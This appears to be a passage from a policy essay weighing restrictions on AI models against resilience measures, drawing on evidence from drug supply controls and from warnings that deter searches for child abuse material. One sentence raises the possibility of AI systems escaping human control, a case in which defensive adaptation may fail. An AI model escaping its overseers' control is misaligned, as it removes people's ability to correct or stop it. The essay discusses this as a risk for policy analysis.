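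Toner distinguishes two policy targets. A frontier target applies to the most capable models at any given time. These models remain expensive, so a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target applies to any model above a set level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. That level gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

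Controls on a fixed capability therefore have the same problem as a compute threshold that has to keep falling. Toner compares this to a world in which making a bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the delay between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its general availability an **adaptation buffer**. During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. To prepare for cyberattacks, they could help critical infrastructure operators improve their security, build the best models into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpile protective equipment and expand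 disease monitoring. Toner offers these as examples and says specialists should choose the actual measures.

A government can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or by delaying their spread. Toner therefore supports some supply-side levers, including delaying open release by months or years. She also thinks export controls could limit how many organisations build frontier models, though they could not stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. She disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about how long restrictions can hold. She reads them as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, although they also see nonproliferation as a way to gain time.

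Ng has moved towards a similar position on cybersecurity. In 2023 he argued that if AI makes software flaws easier to find, defenders gain, because they can fix what they find. In his 2026 letter he still holds that view for the long run, but calls the transition "a legitimate risk". Anthropic's Mythos model was a significant advance in finding flaws, and a well-funded attacker might find one before a poorly funded defender could fix it. Ng wants to keep this period as short as possible. He supports the executive order's defensive measures and its voluntary scheme for sharing frontier models with the government.

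### Resilience as the main strategy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give resilience an even larger role. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet and makes resilience the overall approach to catastrophic risk. Their use of "normal" includes technologies that can transform society, so the word does not mean they expect AI's effects to be small.

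The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues against nonproliferation in more detail. It accepts that people will misuse AI but notes that controlling nuclear weapons involved an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and the essay argues that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Sastry and colleagues would point to advanced chips, though controlling them does little to stop anyone copying a model that already exists.

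Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defence, including resilience, which they call the most neglected kind and say "must become central". They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake.

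### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues develop this general position into a way to list specific measures. They distinguish changes to AI itself, or to who can get it, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and coping with a warmer world.

Adaptation can work at three points. Avoidance makes harmful uses harder or less attractive. Defence makes attempts less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage from those that do.

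| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Make staff contact details harder to find | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files | Plant false documents among the real ones |
| Election manipulation | Criminalise interference, check that social media accounts belong to people | Label the origin of images, help voters assess them | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |
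| Attacks on infrastructure | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers | Find and patch flaws with AI, share warnings | Keep backup power in hospitals, rehearse restarting the grid |

Under the framework, punishing misusers counts as avoidance, so the use-based approach is one part of adaptation. If that approach relies on punishment alone, it leaves out much of adaptation, such as staff training and backups, which a company can put in place without knowing who the attacker is.

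Someone still has to pay for these measures. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how organisations would coordinate once prevention fails. The cause is economic, because a few organisations pay for stronger defences while the benefits are spread across society. For example, a water company pays the full cost of improving its security, but most of the people it protects are its customers and neighbours. Mengesha proposes commitments made in advance, shared protocols and permanent forums for coordination.

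Society can also be slow to act even when it understands a danger. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking came decades after the evidence of harm. Toner's buffer, by comparison, may last only a couple of years.

### Harms without an adequate defence

Curl and Rozenshtein generally prefer defence but make an exception for nuclear weapons. No city can protect itself against one, so governments have had to limit who has them and deter those who do. If nobody can reduce the share of attacks that succeed or the damage each one does, the only terms in the formula for expected harm that policy can reduce are the number of attackers and their access to the weapon.

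Biological weapons are a less extreme case. Vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring would all help, but even a very good defence might not be enough. Stopping 99% of scams would be a good result for a bank, but if a health system stopped 99 of 100 engineered pandemics, the remaining one would still be a catastrophe.

Ng thinks such an attack would remain difficult, because AI can offer advice but the laboratory work is hard. He also expects a warning, since well-funded drug companies should be producing many new cures cheaply before a small group can make a weapon. But that warning might come too late, because new drugs need clinical trials, which Kapoor and colleagues note can take years, and an attacker would not run any.

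Toner acknowledges that her approach might fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. These are good reasons to combine defence with restrictions on the few capabilities that could cause deaths on a very large scale.

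### AI-enabled fraud

Fraud is a much better fit for use-based rules and stronger defences, because each loss is limited and banks can sometimes recover the money. Losses from AI-related scams averaged about $40,000 per complaint in the FBI's figures. Fake emergency calls like the one in Kolkata made up less than 1 per cent of the total, so measures against voice cloning alone would not address most of it. With only one year of figures, nobody can yet tell whether any policy has reduced losses.

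Prosecution can remove a prolific offender and may deter others. But a fraudster can get the money within an hour, as happened in Kolkata, so even a successful investigation would probably come too late to recover it.

Checks by banks can stop a payment without identifying the fraudster. India's reporting system has helped save about 34,000 rupees per complaint, roughly a third of what the man in Kolkata lost. That figure covers all financial fraud, not just fraud using AI, and it doesn't measure how much banks would have recovered without the system.

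Checks also delay honest customers. Suppose a bank handles 10 million transfers a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A check that catches 80 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate transfers would stop 800 frauds and delay about 10,000 legitimate transfers, or more than 12 for every fraud stopped. But a delay of a few hours usually does the customer little harm, whereas a user may get no benefit at all from a model that refuses a request.

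**Reimbursement duties** move the loss from the victim to a financial company. They reduce fraud only if companies respond by stopping more suspicious payments, because otherwise the fraudster still keeps the money. The US rule on card charges covers only unauthorised charges, so a similar rule would not have helped the man in Kolkata, who made the transfer himself. Britain closed much of this gap for domestic bank transfers in October 2024 by requiring payment companies to reimburse most victims who had been tricked into paying. A generous rule could make some customers less careful, although being deceived is unpleasant even for those who are reimbursed.

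Model restrictions are more useful against some types of fraud than others. A filter against phishing would also block ordinary marketing, but voice cloning is easier to restrict because the company can ask for proof of the speaker's consent. This would only slightly inconvenience a legitimate user such as an audiobook narrator, yet most of the companies that Consumer Reports assessed had no basic safeguard of this kind. A consent check would stop some casual fraudsters, but others could switch to an open-weight model without one.

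## Does cutting supply work, or do sellers adapt? Evidence from illegal drugs

For decades, governments have tried to reduce both the supply of illegal drugs and the demand for them. Sellers and users have found ways around the restrictions, as fraudsters do when they switch to a voice-cloning model without safeguards. The results of these government efforts help show when cutting supply reduces harm and how long the effect lasts.

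### How enforcement raises prices

Police rarely seize enough of a drug to leave buyers with none, so enforcement reduces drug use mostly by raising prices. Sellers lose shipments, spend money avoiding the police and want compensation for the risk of prison. They pass these costs on to buyers, some of whom then buy less.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, express this as a formula for the price in a competitive market:

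*price = (production cost + avoidance cost) × (1 + odds of capture) + odds of capture × penalty*

The odds of capture are the probability that the police catch a shipment divided by the probability that they don't. Suppose a unit of a drug costs $10 to produce and $10 to hide, and the police catch one shipment in five. A seller who gets caught loses the drugs and faces a further penalty equivalent to $100 per unit. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, so the price is $20 × 1.25 + 0.25 × $100 = $50, which is five times the cost of production. If the government raises the penalty to $120 and sellers spend the same amount on hiding, the price rises 10 per cent, to $55.

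The effect of that 10 per cent rise depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of −0.5, use falls by 5 per cent. Sellers then sell 95 per cent of the old quantity at 110 per cent of the old price, so their revenue rises by 4.5 per cent (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). At an elasticity of −1.5, use falls by 15 per cent and revenue falls by 6.5 per cent (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). Enforcement reduces use in both cases, but in the first it also brings more money into the drug trade.

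Becker and his co-authors think demand for illegal drugs is probably inelastic. Most estimates of its price elasticity centre on about −0.5, although the data are too scarce for any of them to be reliable, and demand for an addictive drug probably responds more in the long run. If demand is this inelastic, tougher enforcement increases the resources spent on smuggling, hiding and guarding drugs. Sellers who escape capture also make larger profits, which they can use to bribe officials.

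Because of these costs, enforcement must prevent a lot of harm to be worthwhile. Suppose users buy 100 units at $50 each, and enforcement pushes the price up to $55. They then buy 95 units, and their spending rises from $5,000 to $5,225. In a competitive market, the extra $225 covers the sellers' extra costs. Users also give up five units for which they would have paid about $260. The policy breaks even only if each of those five units would have done nearly $100 of harm, about twice what users pay for it. This calculation leaves out the cost of police and prisons.

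Becker and colleagues conclude that a tax on legal sales could reduce consumption more cheaply than prohibition, because the higher price would raise revenue for the government instead of paying for smuggling. This depends on legalisation not greatly increasing demand, and they admit the evidence on that is unclear. They also see a stronger case for persuading people not to use illegal drugs, because persuasion can work even if buyers hardly respond to price, and it reduces sellers' revenue.

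### The cost of reducing cocaine use

In *Controlling Cocaine*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Rydell and Everingham (1994) compared supply and demand programmes. They estimated how much more each programme would have to spend in one year to reduce US cocaine consumption by 1 per cent of a year's total. They counted reductions over 15 years, discounted at 4 per cent a year.

Three of the programmes act on supply. Source-country control destroys crops and seizes drugs in the countries that produce cocaine, interdiction seizes shipments on their way to the United States, and domestic enforcement targets dealers inside the country. The fourth treats heavy users, meaning people who take cocaine at least once a week.

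| Programme | Spending in 1992 | Cost of a 1% cut at elasticity −0.38 | Cost at −0.5 (main estimate) | Cost at −0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-country control | $0.9 billion | $1,084 million | $783 million | $474 million |
| Interdiction | $1.7 billion | $505 million | $366 million | $222 million |
| Domestic enforcement | $9.5 billion | $330 million | $246 million | $154 million |
| Treatment of heavy users | $0.9 billion | $35 million | $34 million | $31 million |

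Rydell and Everingham calculate that spending an extra $246 million on domestic enforcement would raise suppliers' costs by about $750 million, or 2 per cent of the $37.6 billion that users spent on cocaine each year. Suppliers would pass this cost on by raising the price 2 per cent, and at a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, consumption would fall by 1 per cent.

Seizures closer to the source achieve less because suppliers can replace the drug more cheaply there. A kilogram cost about $4,400 at a South American airstrip, $17,000 on arrival in the United States and well over $100,000 on the street.

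The treatment estimate is calculated differently because treatment reduces consumption directly, rather than through the price. At an average cost of $1,740, $34 million pays for about 19,500 treatments. Each lasts about 0.3 years on average, and roughly 80 per cent of patients stay off cocaine during that time, which prevents about 5,000 person-years of heavy use. Treatment also leads 13 per cent of patients to give up heavy use afterwards. Some of them relapse, but over the next 14 years this prevents the equivalent of about 20,000 more person-years. Since a heavy user consumes about 120 grams a year, the total saving is about 3 tonnes, or 1 per cent of the 300 tonnes that Americans consumed annually.

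Treatment had only a 13 per cent success rate, but each success removed a lot of demand because heavy users, who made up less than a quarter of cocaine users, consumed about two-thirds of the cocaine. In the model, treatment also reduced users' total spending on cocaine, while the supply programmes increased it.

Prohibition itself may still raise prices a great deal. Rydell and Everingham cite a 1990 estimate that legal cocaine would cost about one-eighth of the street price. But stepping up enforcement of the existing ban did not stop cocaine's price, adjusted for inflation and purity, from falling by more than four-fifths in the 15 years to 1992.

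### How far to trust the estimates

In 1999 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that the RAND study was useful for thinking about the cocaine market but gave no usable findings about which policy was most cost-effective. It said that Rydell and Everingham had made many unsubstantiated assumptions, and that plausible changes to them could alter the main conclusions as well as the exact figures.

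The committee was just as critical of a rival study from the Institute for Defense Analyses. That 1997 study estimated that a 1 per cent reduction through interdiction near the source would cost a few tens of millions of dollars, roughly what RAND had estimated for treatment. It attributed every departure from a smooth decline in cocaine prices to interdiction, although other events could also have moved prices. Politicians had already used both studies in budget disputes. The director of the White House drug office cited RAND to support treatment, and the National Research Council notes that others used the rival study to defend spending on interdiction.

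A year later, RAND researchers Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham (2000) argued in *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study* that most of the criticisms reflected an incomplete understanding of the model or made little difference to its results. They accepted that two might be valid: the data on treatment might be too weak to support the model, and price changes might pass down the supply chain differently than the model assumed.

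How prices pass down the supply chain matters most for source-country control. In the RAND model, each stage mostly adds its own costs to the price, so doubling the $4,400 source price would raise the street price by only a few per cent. If every dealer instead charged a fixed percentage mark-up, the street price would double too, and action at the source would look far more effective.

The treatment data also have a serious weakness. Rydell and Everingham estimated the lasting effect of treatment by comparing patients who stayed for more than three months with those who left earlier. People who stay may be more determined to quit, so some would probably have stopped anyway. But patients' lower use during treatment accounts for a fifth of the benefit, and that would remain even if treatment had no lasting effect. Cutting use by 1 per cent would then cost about $170 million, still less than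 the $246 million for domestic enforcement. The case for treatment over arresting dealers is therefore reasonably strong, though the exact ratio is unreliable.

The study did not cover prevention programmes or the punishment of users, so it is evidence for only one kind of demand-side lever.

### A shortage of fentanyl

The RAND model also leaves out the possibility of a shortage. In *Enforcement or Treatment?* (1996), a journal version of the study, Rydell, Caulkins and Everingham explain that the land, labour and chemicals needed for cocaine are not scarce. They therefore treat enforcement as a tax on suppliers and assume it cannot create a national shortage. Thirty years later, Caulkins and five other researchers argued that there had probably been a shortage of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid made from industrial chemicals known as precursors.

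Fatal overdoses from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in the United States over 15 years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. Deaths began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by over a third. To explain this sudden drop, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that there was a major disruption in supply, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

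Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, describes several pieces of evidence for a shortage:

- The average purity of the fentanyl powder that American police seized fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 11 per cent at the end of 2024. Dealers who are short of a drug often dilute it instead of raising the price.
- The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Less police work could also explain this, but that seems unlikely given how much political attention fentanyl was getting.
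- From July 2023, drug users on the social media site Reddit complained much more often of a "drought". Moderators temporarily banned such posts, and the complaints surged again after the ban ended in mid-2024.

Canadian opioid deaths also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, along with hospital admissions and ambulance calls. A police crackdown at the Mexican border or a conflict between Mexican cartels should have had little effect on Canada, because Canadian producers mostly import precursors and make fentanyl themselves, while Mexican groups supply the United States with the finished drug. Canadian laboratories also found dealers replacing fentanyl with similar drugs, which often happens when the main drug is scarce. Since producers in Mexico and Canada both rely on Chinese precursors, the researchers concluded that the disruption probably began in China.

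The case for a shortage is stronger than the case that China caused it. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate on drug enforcement in November 2023, after deaths had begun to fall. China then tightened its rules on precursors and removed online advertisements for them. These measures could have prolonged the decline but could not have started it, and critics doubt that China took effective action before June 2023. Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) quotes Reuter, one of the study's authors, as saying "we thought we could make a case", and notes that information about what China did is limited. The evidence of supply problems in 2024 is better. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported in April 2025 that purity had fallen throughout the previous year, and that many producers in Mexico seemed to be struggling to get some key precursors.

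The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* reports that the researchers do not expect the shortage to last indefinitely, because producers often adapt quickly to new restrictions and earlier controls on precursors often had only brief effects. They also consider treatment and prevention essential. Reuter and his colleagues think a more recent slowdown in the decline may mean that producers have found other sources.

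### The dispute over the fentanyl evidence

In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the analysis by comparing the DEA's national purity figures with fentanyl deaths per person in each region. If purity drove deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose and fallen when it fell.

| Region | Change in death rate while measured purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change in death rate while purity more than halved (October 2023 to September 2024) |
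|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Overdose deaths rose with purity only in the West. Dasgupta and colleagues also found that national overdose deaths correlated more strongly with inflation (0.63) than the original study had reported for purity (0.37). Inflation doesn't directly cause or prevent overdoses. Inflation and deaths probably moved together because both rose and fell around the pandemic, and the same could be true of purity and deaths.

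The purity figures are unreliable. In 2023 the DEA began focusing on larger, wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer. That may have exaggerated both the rise in purity and the later fall. The Canadian evidence is also less consistent at the local level. In Toronto, deaths peaked around the start of 2021, but average purity stayed high until early 2024.

These criticisms seriously weaken the purity evidence, but they do less to rule out a shortage. If the measured rise in purity was partly an artefact of sampling, deaths would not necessarily have risen with it. Each regional comparison also covers only 12 to 15 months, which makes a real effect hard to detect. The critics' better argument is that deaths had already peaked in some states by 2021, so a shortage that began in 2023 cannot explain the whole decline.

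Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* makes a different objection, that lower purity means less fentanyl in each pill or bag but not necessarily fewer pills or bags sold. The distinction is fair, although weaker doses could still save lives.

Another possible explanation is that deaths were returning to their earlier trend after the pandemic, but this cannot account for the whole fall. In a paper summarised by the Cato Institute, Burke and Jalal argue that overdose deaths have grown exponentially since the 1970s and rose above that trend during the pandemic. They accept that a shortage may have contributed to the later fall. In *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*, Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026) found that deaths in 2024 fell well below the trend.

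Demand-side measures do not seem to explain the fall either. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) covers two that expanded in 2023. Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription, but an early study found that only about 9 per cent of pharmacies stocked it. Canada did the same seven years earlier, yet its deaths fell at about the same time as American deaths. The US government also let more doctors prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The monthly number of prescribers grew from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000, but the number of patients hardly changed.

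Midgette and Reuter note that deaths from stimulants without fentanyl stayed about level while fentanyl deaths halved, which suggests a cause specific to fentanyl rather than a general improvement after the pandemic. They still think several causes contributed. One may be xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that dealers increasingly mixed with fentanyl. It can cause severe wounds, and some users responded by taking less or by smoking the drug instead of injecting it. If this reduced deaths, it did so because a change in supply made users more cautious, which is different from the effect of a simple shortage or a treatment programme.

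A shortage probably explains part of the decline, but nobody has shown how much. The episode shows that the RAND assumption about cocaine may not hold for a synthetic drug whose producers depend on a few chemicals.

### Recovery and substitution

The US government caused a clearer shortage in 1995, when the DEA shut down two companies that it believed supplied more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied the effects in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines halved, and admissions for treatment fell by 35 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

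The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their old levels within 18 months. This intervention is stronger evidence than China's measures that cutting the supply of precursors can reduce harm, because its timing is much better documented. But it also shows how quickly producers can find new suppliers, even after losing the source of half their chemicals.

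A supply cut can also send users to a more dangerous product. In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, replaced its pills with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve, and so harder to misuse. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising that month and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths grew faster in places where people had more access to heroin and prescription opioids before the change. The paper estimates that each death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

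Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*. They compared states by their rates of OxyContin misuse before the change. The states with the highest rates later had the largest falls in misuse, but also the largest rises in heroin deaths. This pattern makes a national trend in heroin use a less likely explanation. The new pill reduced OxyContin misuse but not total deaths, because users had a substitute.

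Some supply cuts have better results. A heroin shortage in Australia in the early 2000s led to a 60 per cent fall in opioid overdose deaths, according to Petrova. Methamphetamine use increased soon afterwards, but Reuter told Filter that a fair reading of the evidence would still show substantial benefits. Even a temporary shortage can be worthwhile, because the people it saves may get treatment before supplies recover. A government judging any such policy has to count deaths from all the likely substitutes as well as from the drug it restricted.

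### What carries over to AI

Drug precursors resemble the scarce inputs to AI. Restricting either can work only while producers have no other source. Controls on advanced chips have an advantage here, because a new maker of chipmaking machines would take far longer to establish than a new chemical supplier.

The OxyContin case suggests how restrictions on individual AI services could fail. If a service blocks a harmful request, some users will give up, but others may move to an open-weight model with no filter or record of their use. The restriction could still reduce harm if the alternative is less capable or harder to use. A fall in misuse on the original service would not be enough to show that the restriction had worked.

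RAND's figures for treatment apply less well to fraud. Treatment can reduce a heavy user's demand for cocaine, but no comparable treatment reduces a fraudster's desire for money. Demand-side levers against fraud would have to rely much more on deterrence, which RAND did not study.

The price formula is also of little use once someone has released a model's weights, because there is almost no production cost for enforcement to raise. Drug producers have to replace every shipment they lose, but anyone with the weights can make another copy for almost nothing. The police can still punish people who distribute or misuse the model.

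## Can users be deterred? Evidence from child sexual abuse material

Demand-side levers against most kinds of AI misuse depend on deterrence, and efforts against child sexual abuse material offer some evidence of how well deterrence works. Many countries punish people simply for possessing such material, and several large websites warn people who search for it. Researchers have studied how users respond to millions of those warnings, but they have learned much less about the effect of the punishments.

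### Why possession is a crime

The economic argument for punishing possession grew out of *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a US Supreme Court case about a seller. The Court upheld a ban on distributing CSAM partly because the images are a permanent record of the abuse, so circulating them harms the child again. It also reasoned that sales give producers a motive. Since producers work in secret but need a visible network to sell what they make, the Court concluded that severe penalties for sellers and advertisers might be the only practical way to "dry up the market".

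In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the US Supreme Court extended this reasoning to buyers. The Court had ruled in 1969 that a state could not punish someone for keeping obscene material at home, because the state may not control a person's private thoughts. The justices held that Ohio's law was different because it aimed to protect the children in the images, not the minds of viewers. They thought it reasonable for Ohio to expect that punishing possession would reduce demand, and therefore production.

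Ohio also argued that much of the market had gone underground since 1982, which made it very hard to solve the problem by pursuing only producers and distributors. By 1990, 19 states had banned possession. The justices added that a ban encourages people to destroy the images they have, and that abusers sometimes use such images to draw in other children. But they asked only whether Ohio's expectation about the market was reasonable, and they cited no data showing that possession laws had reduced production.

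A 1996 federal law raised the question of whether the market argument also covers images made without a child. It extended the ban to pictures that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The US Supreme Court struck that part down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that if no child took part, the image recorded no abuse and selling it gave nobody a reason to commit any.

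The government argued that realistic artificial images circulate alongside real ones and help sustain the trade. The Court thought it more likely that artificial images would displace real ones, because few producers would risk prison by abusing a real child if buyers could not tell the two apart. In economic terms, the government saw artificial images as a complement to real ones, and the Court saw them as a substitute, as heroin was for OxyContin. Which view is right depends on how buyers behave, and the Court relied on reasoning instead of data about buyers.

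Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the link between artificial images and actual abuse was too weak to put the images entirely outside free speech protection. In her separate opinion, reproduced in the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, she would still have upheld the ban on images made entirely by computer, partly because defendants caught with real images might claim they were artificial. She accepted that perhaps no defendant had yet succeeded with this defence, but considered the worry reasonable because computer graphics were improving so fast. AI image generators have since made this worry more pressing.

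### When nobody pays

The justices in 1982 were thinking of films and magazines, which somebody had to print, ship and sell. People now exchange much of the material as files, without payment, often over peer-to-peer networks that connect their computers directly, and an extra copy costs almost nothing.

Price elasticity of demand is of little use in such a market, because enforcement cannot raise a price of zero by any percentage. Enforcement can only deter users in other ways, such as by increasing the time and effort needed to get the material or the risk of arrest. The link between demand and production is also weaker than the Court assumed. Someone who copies an old file pays nobody to commit new abuse, although people who produce material to trade it or gain standing in a group still have a reason to want an audience.

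The Court's other argument, that circulating the images harms the victim, still applies when no one pays for them. Free exchange also blurs the line between supply and demand, because people who download files often share them too. Deterring someone who does both removes a distributor as well as a viewer.

### Experiments with decoy websites

Researchers cannot offer people real CSAM, so they have built decoy websites instead. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised a fake site that promised free pornography to users who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. They randomly assigned 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to visit it to three groups. Of the men sent straight to the landing page, 60 per cent tried to enter the site. The figure was 43 per cent among men who first saw a text warning that sharing sexual images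 of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, and 38 per cent among men who saw the same warning with an animation.

The text warning turned away about 28 per cent of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter, and the animated one about 37 per cent. Because the warnings were assigned at random, differences between the men are unlikely to explain these results. But the site tested willingness to share an image, which is different from searching for CSAM.

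A follow-up study, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), tested behaviour closer to viewing, using a decoy that claimed to offer legal pornography featuring very young adults. Of the 474 men in the study, three quarters of those who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw one. Messages offering therapy worked as well, or nearly as well, as messages threatening consequences. Each group had only 100 to 137 men, too few to rank the messages with much confidence. Adding an image did not help this time.

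These results could overstate or understate the effect on people who want CSAM. A man who leaves a legal pornography site gives up little, because he can find plenty of others. Someone looking for illegal images may want them more, but also has much more to lose from getting caught.

### Warnings on real services

Evaluations of live services don't need stand-ins, but their comparisons are weaker. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined a chatbot that appeared on Pornhub in the UK when someone searched for CSAM. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studied a change in Google's warning. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested messages on a search engine for the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through software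 designed to hide their identity.

| Service | Scale | Searching after the warning | Clicks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub, UK, 2022–23 | Chatbot shown 2.8 million times | No repeat search in 82% of warned sessions | 490, or about 1 in 5,700 |
| Google Search, nine countries, 2025 | Sample of about 697,000 sessions | Share of sessions with a repeat search down 3.8 percentage points | 0.73% of sessions |
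| Dark-web search engine, 2025 | 3.1 million blocked searches in 140 days | No detectable change | 12.4% of warnings |

The 82 per cent figure comes from sessions in which Pornhub users saw a warning, and the evaluation had no comparable group who saw none. Some of those users would have stopped anyway, if only because the site showed them a warning page instead of results. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the British charity whose helpline the chatbot promoted, reports that searches for sexual images of children rose again when the site switched the chatbot off for a month. This comparison is more useful and suggests that the chatbot had some effect of its own, though one month on one site is limited evidence.

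Since 2013, Google has shown a warning above the results of searches related to child sexual abuse material. In the six months to January 2025, the warning appeared about 20 million times a month, sometimes to people who were only following a news story. In February 2025 Google replaced a message that focused on reporting illegal images with one about the consequences of looking for them and where to get confidential help.

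Umbach and colleagues compared nine countries that got the new message with five where Google showed no warning. They assumed that, without the new message, the share of sessions with a repeat search would have changed by the same amount in both groups, and they attributed any extra fall in the first group to the message. They estimated that the message reduced this share by 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. The estimate rose to 5.6 points when they looked only at European countries.

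The method works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the researchers had only three weeks of earlier data to check this. A criminal case in Denmark also distorted the figures for two weeks because it sent curious readers to Google. Several of the researchers work for Google. Even so, the estimate is more informative than Pornhub's 82 per cent because it has a comparison group. It measures only the benefit of a better message, so the effect of having a warning at all could be larger.

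One dark web search engine refuses any search containing a banned term and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. Ó Ciardha and colleagues recorded 70 days with the old warning, then rotated nine new messages for another 70, showing them at random on every tenth day. The share of warnings that led to a click on the link rose from 8.7 to 15.7 per cent. A message about the harm to children did best.

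On the random days, even a message with no persuasive content led to a click 12.2 per cent of the time, so the new page's clearer layout probably produced about half of the improvement.

The new messages did not detectably change how often people searched for CSAM, but the estimate was imprecise and could not rule out a fall of about a fifth or a rise of about a tenth. The researchers suggest that earlier measures may already have driven away the people who were easiest to deter.

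Click rates on the three services range from 1 in 5,700 to about 1 in 8. A Google user who sees the warning can still click on news and educational results, while the dark-web engine shows only the warning and a link to a survey. People may also feel safer asking for help when nobody can identify them. The dark-web figures are counts of warnings rather than people, so someone who makes ten blocked searches is counted ten times.

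### From an abandoned search to fewer victims

An abandoned search protects a child only if it leads to a lasting change in the user's behavior. The Google study followed each user for a single session, and the dark-web study could not follow individuals at all, so neither could show whether anyone had stopped for good.

Clicks for help have a similar weakness, because the studies did not measure what happened after the click. Of every 1,000 dark-web warnings, about 124 lead to a click. If one in ten of those visitors finished a self-help programme and a quarter of those who finished gave up CSAM (both invented figures), about three people would stop for every 1,000 warnings. At Google's click rate, the same assumptions would give about one person for every 5,500 sessions. But a warning costs almost nothing to show and hardly inconveniences someone who sees it by mistake, so even a very low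 success rate could justify it.

Lätth and colleagues tested online therapy with dark-web users in a randomised trial published in 2022. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that such programmes can reduce risk, but add that few people take them up.

Surveys of users are more encouraging than the logs. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 people who were looking for CSAM. Of those who had seen a warning, 17 per cent said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. Counting reflection as success is generous, since a person can reflect and still keep searching. But the survey probably missed people who had seen a warning and stopped searching altogether.

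Warnings are likely to work best on people whose intentions are weakest. On Pornhub, a small group kept searching despite the chatbot. Safe Online's *Deterrence and help-seeking* (2024) notes that some people turn to CSAM out of loneliness or boredom, and some out of a sexual interest in children, and that a message written for one kind of viewer may not deter another. The dark-web results fit this pattern, because people who have installed special software are usually more determined than someone typing into Google.

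Committed offenders may do most of the harm. If a small share of users accounts for most of the sharing, much as heavy users accounted for most cocaine use, turning away half of all searchers could reduce sharing by much less than half. Production is probably even more concentrated, and search-engine warnings are not aimed at people who are already abusing a child.

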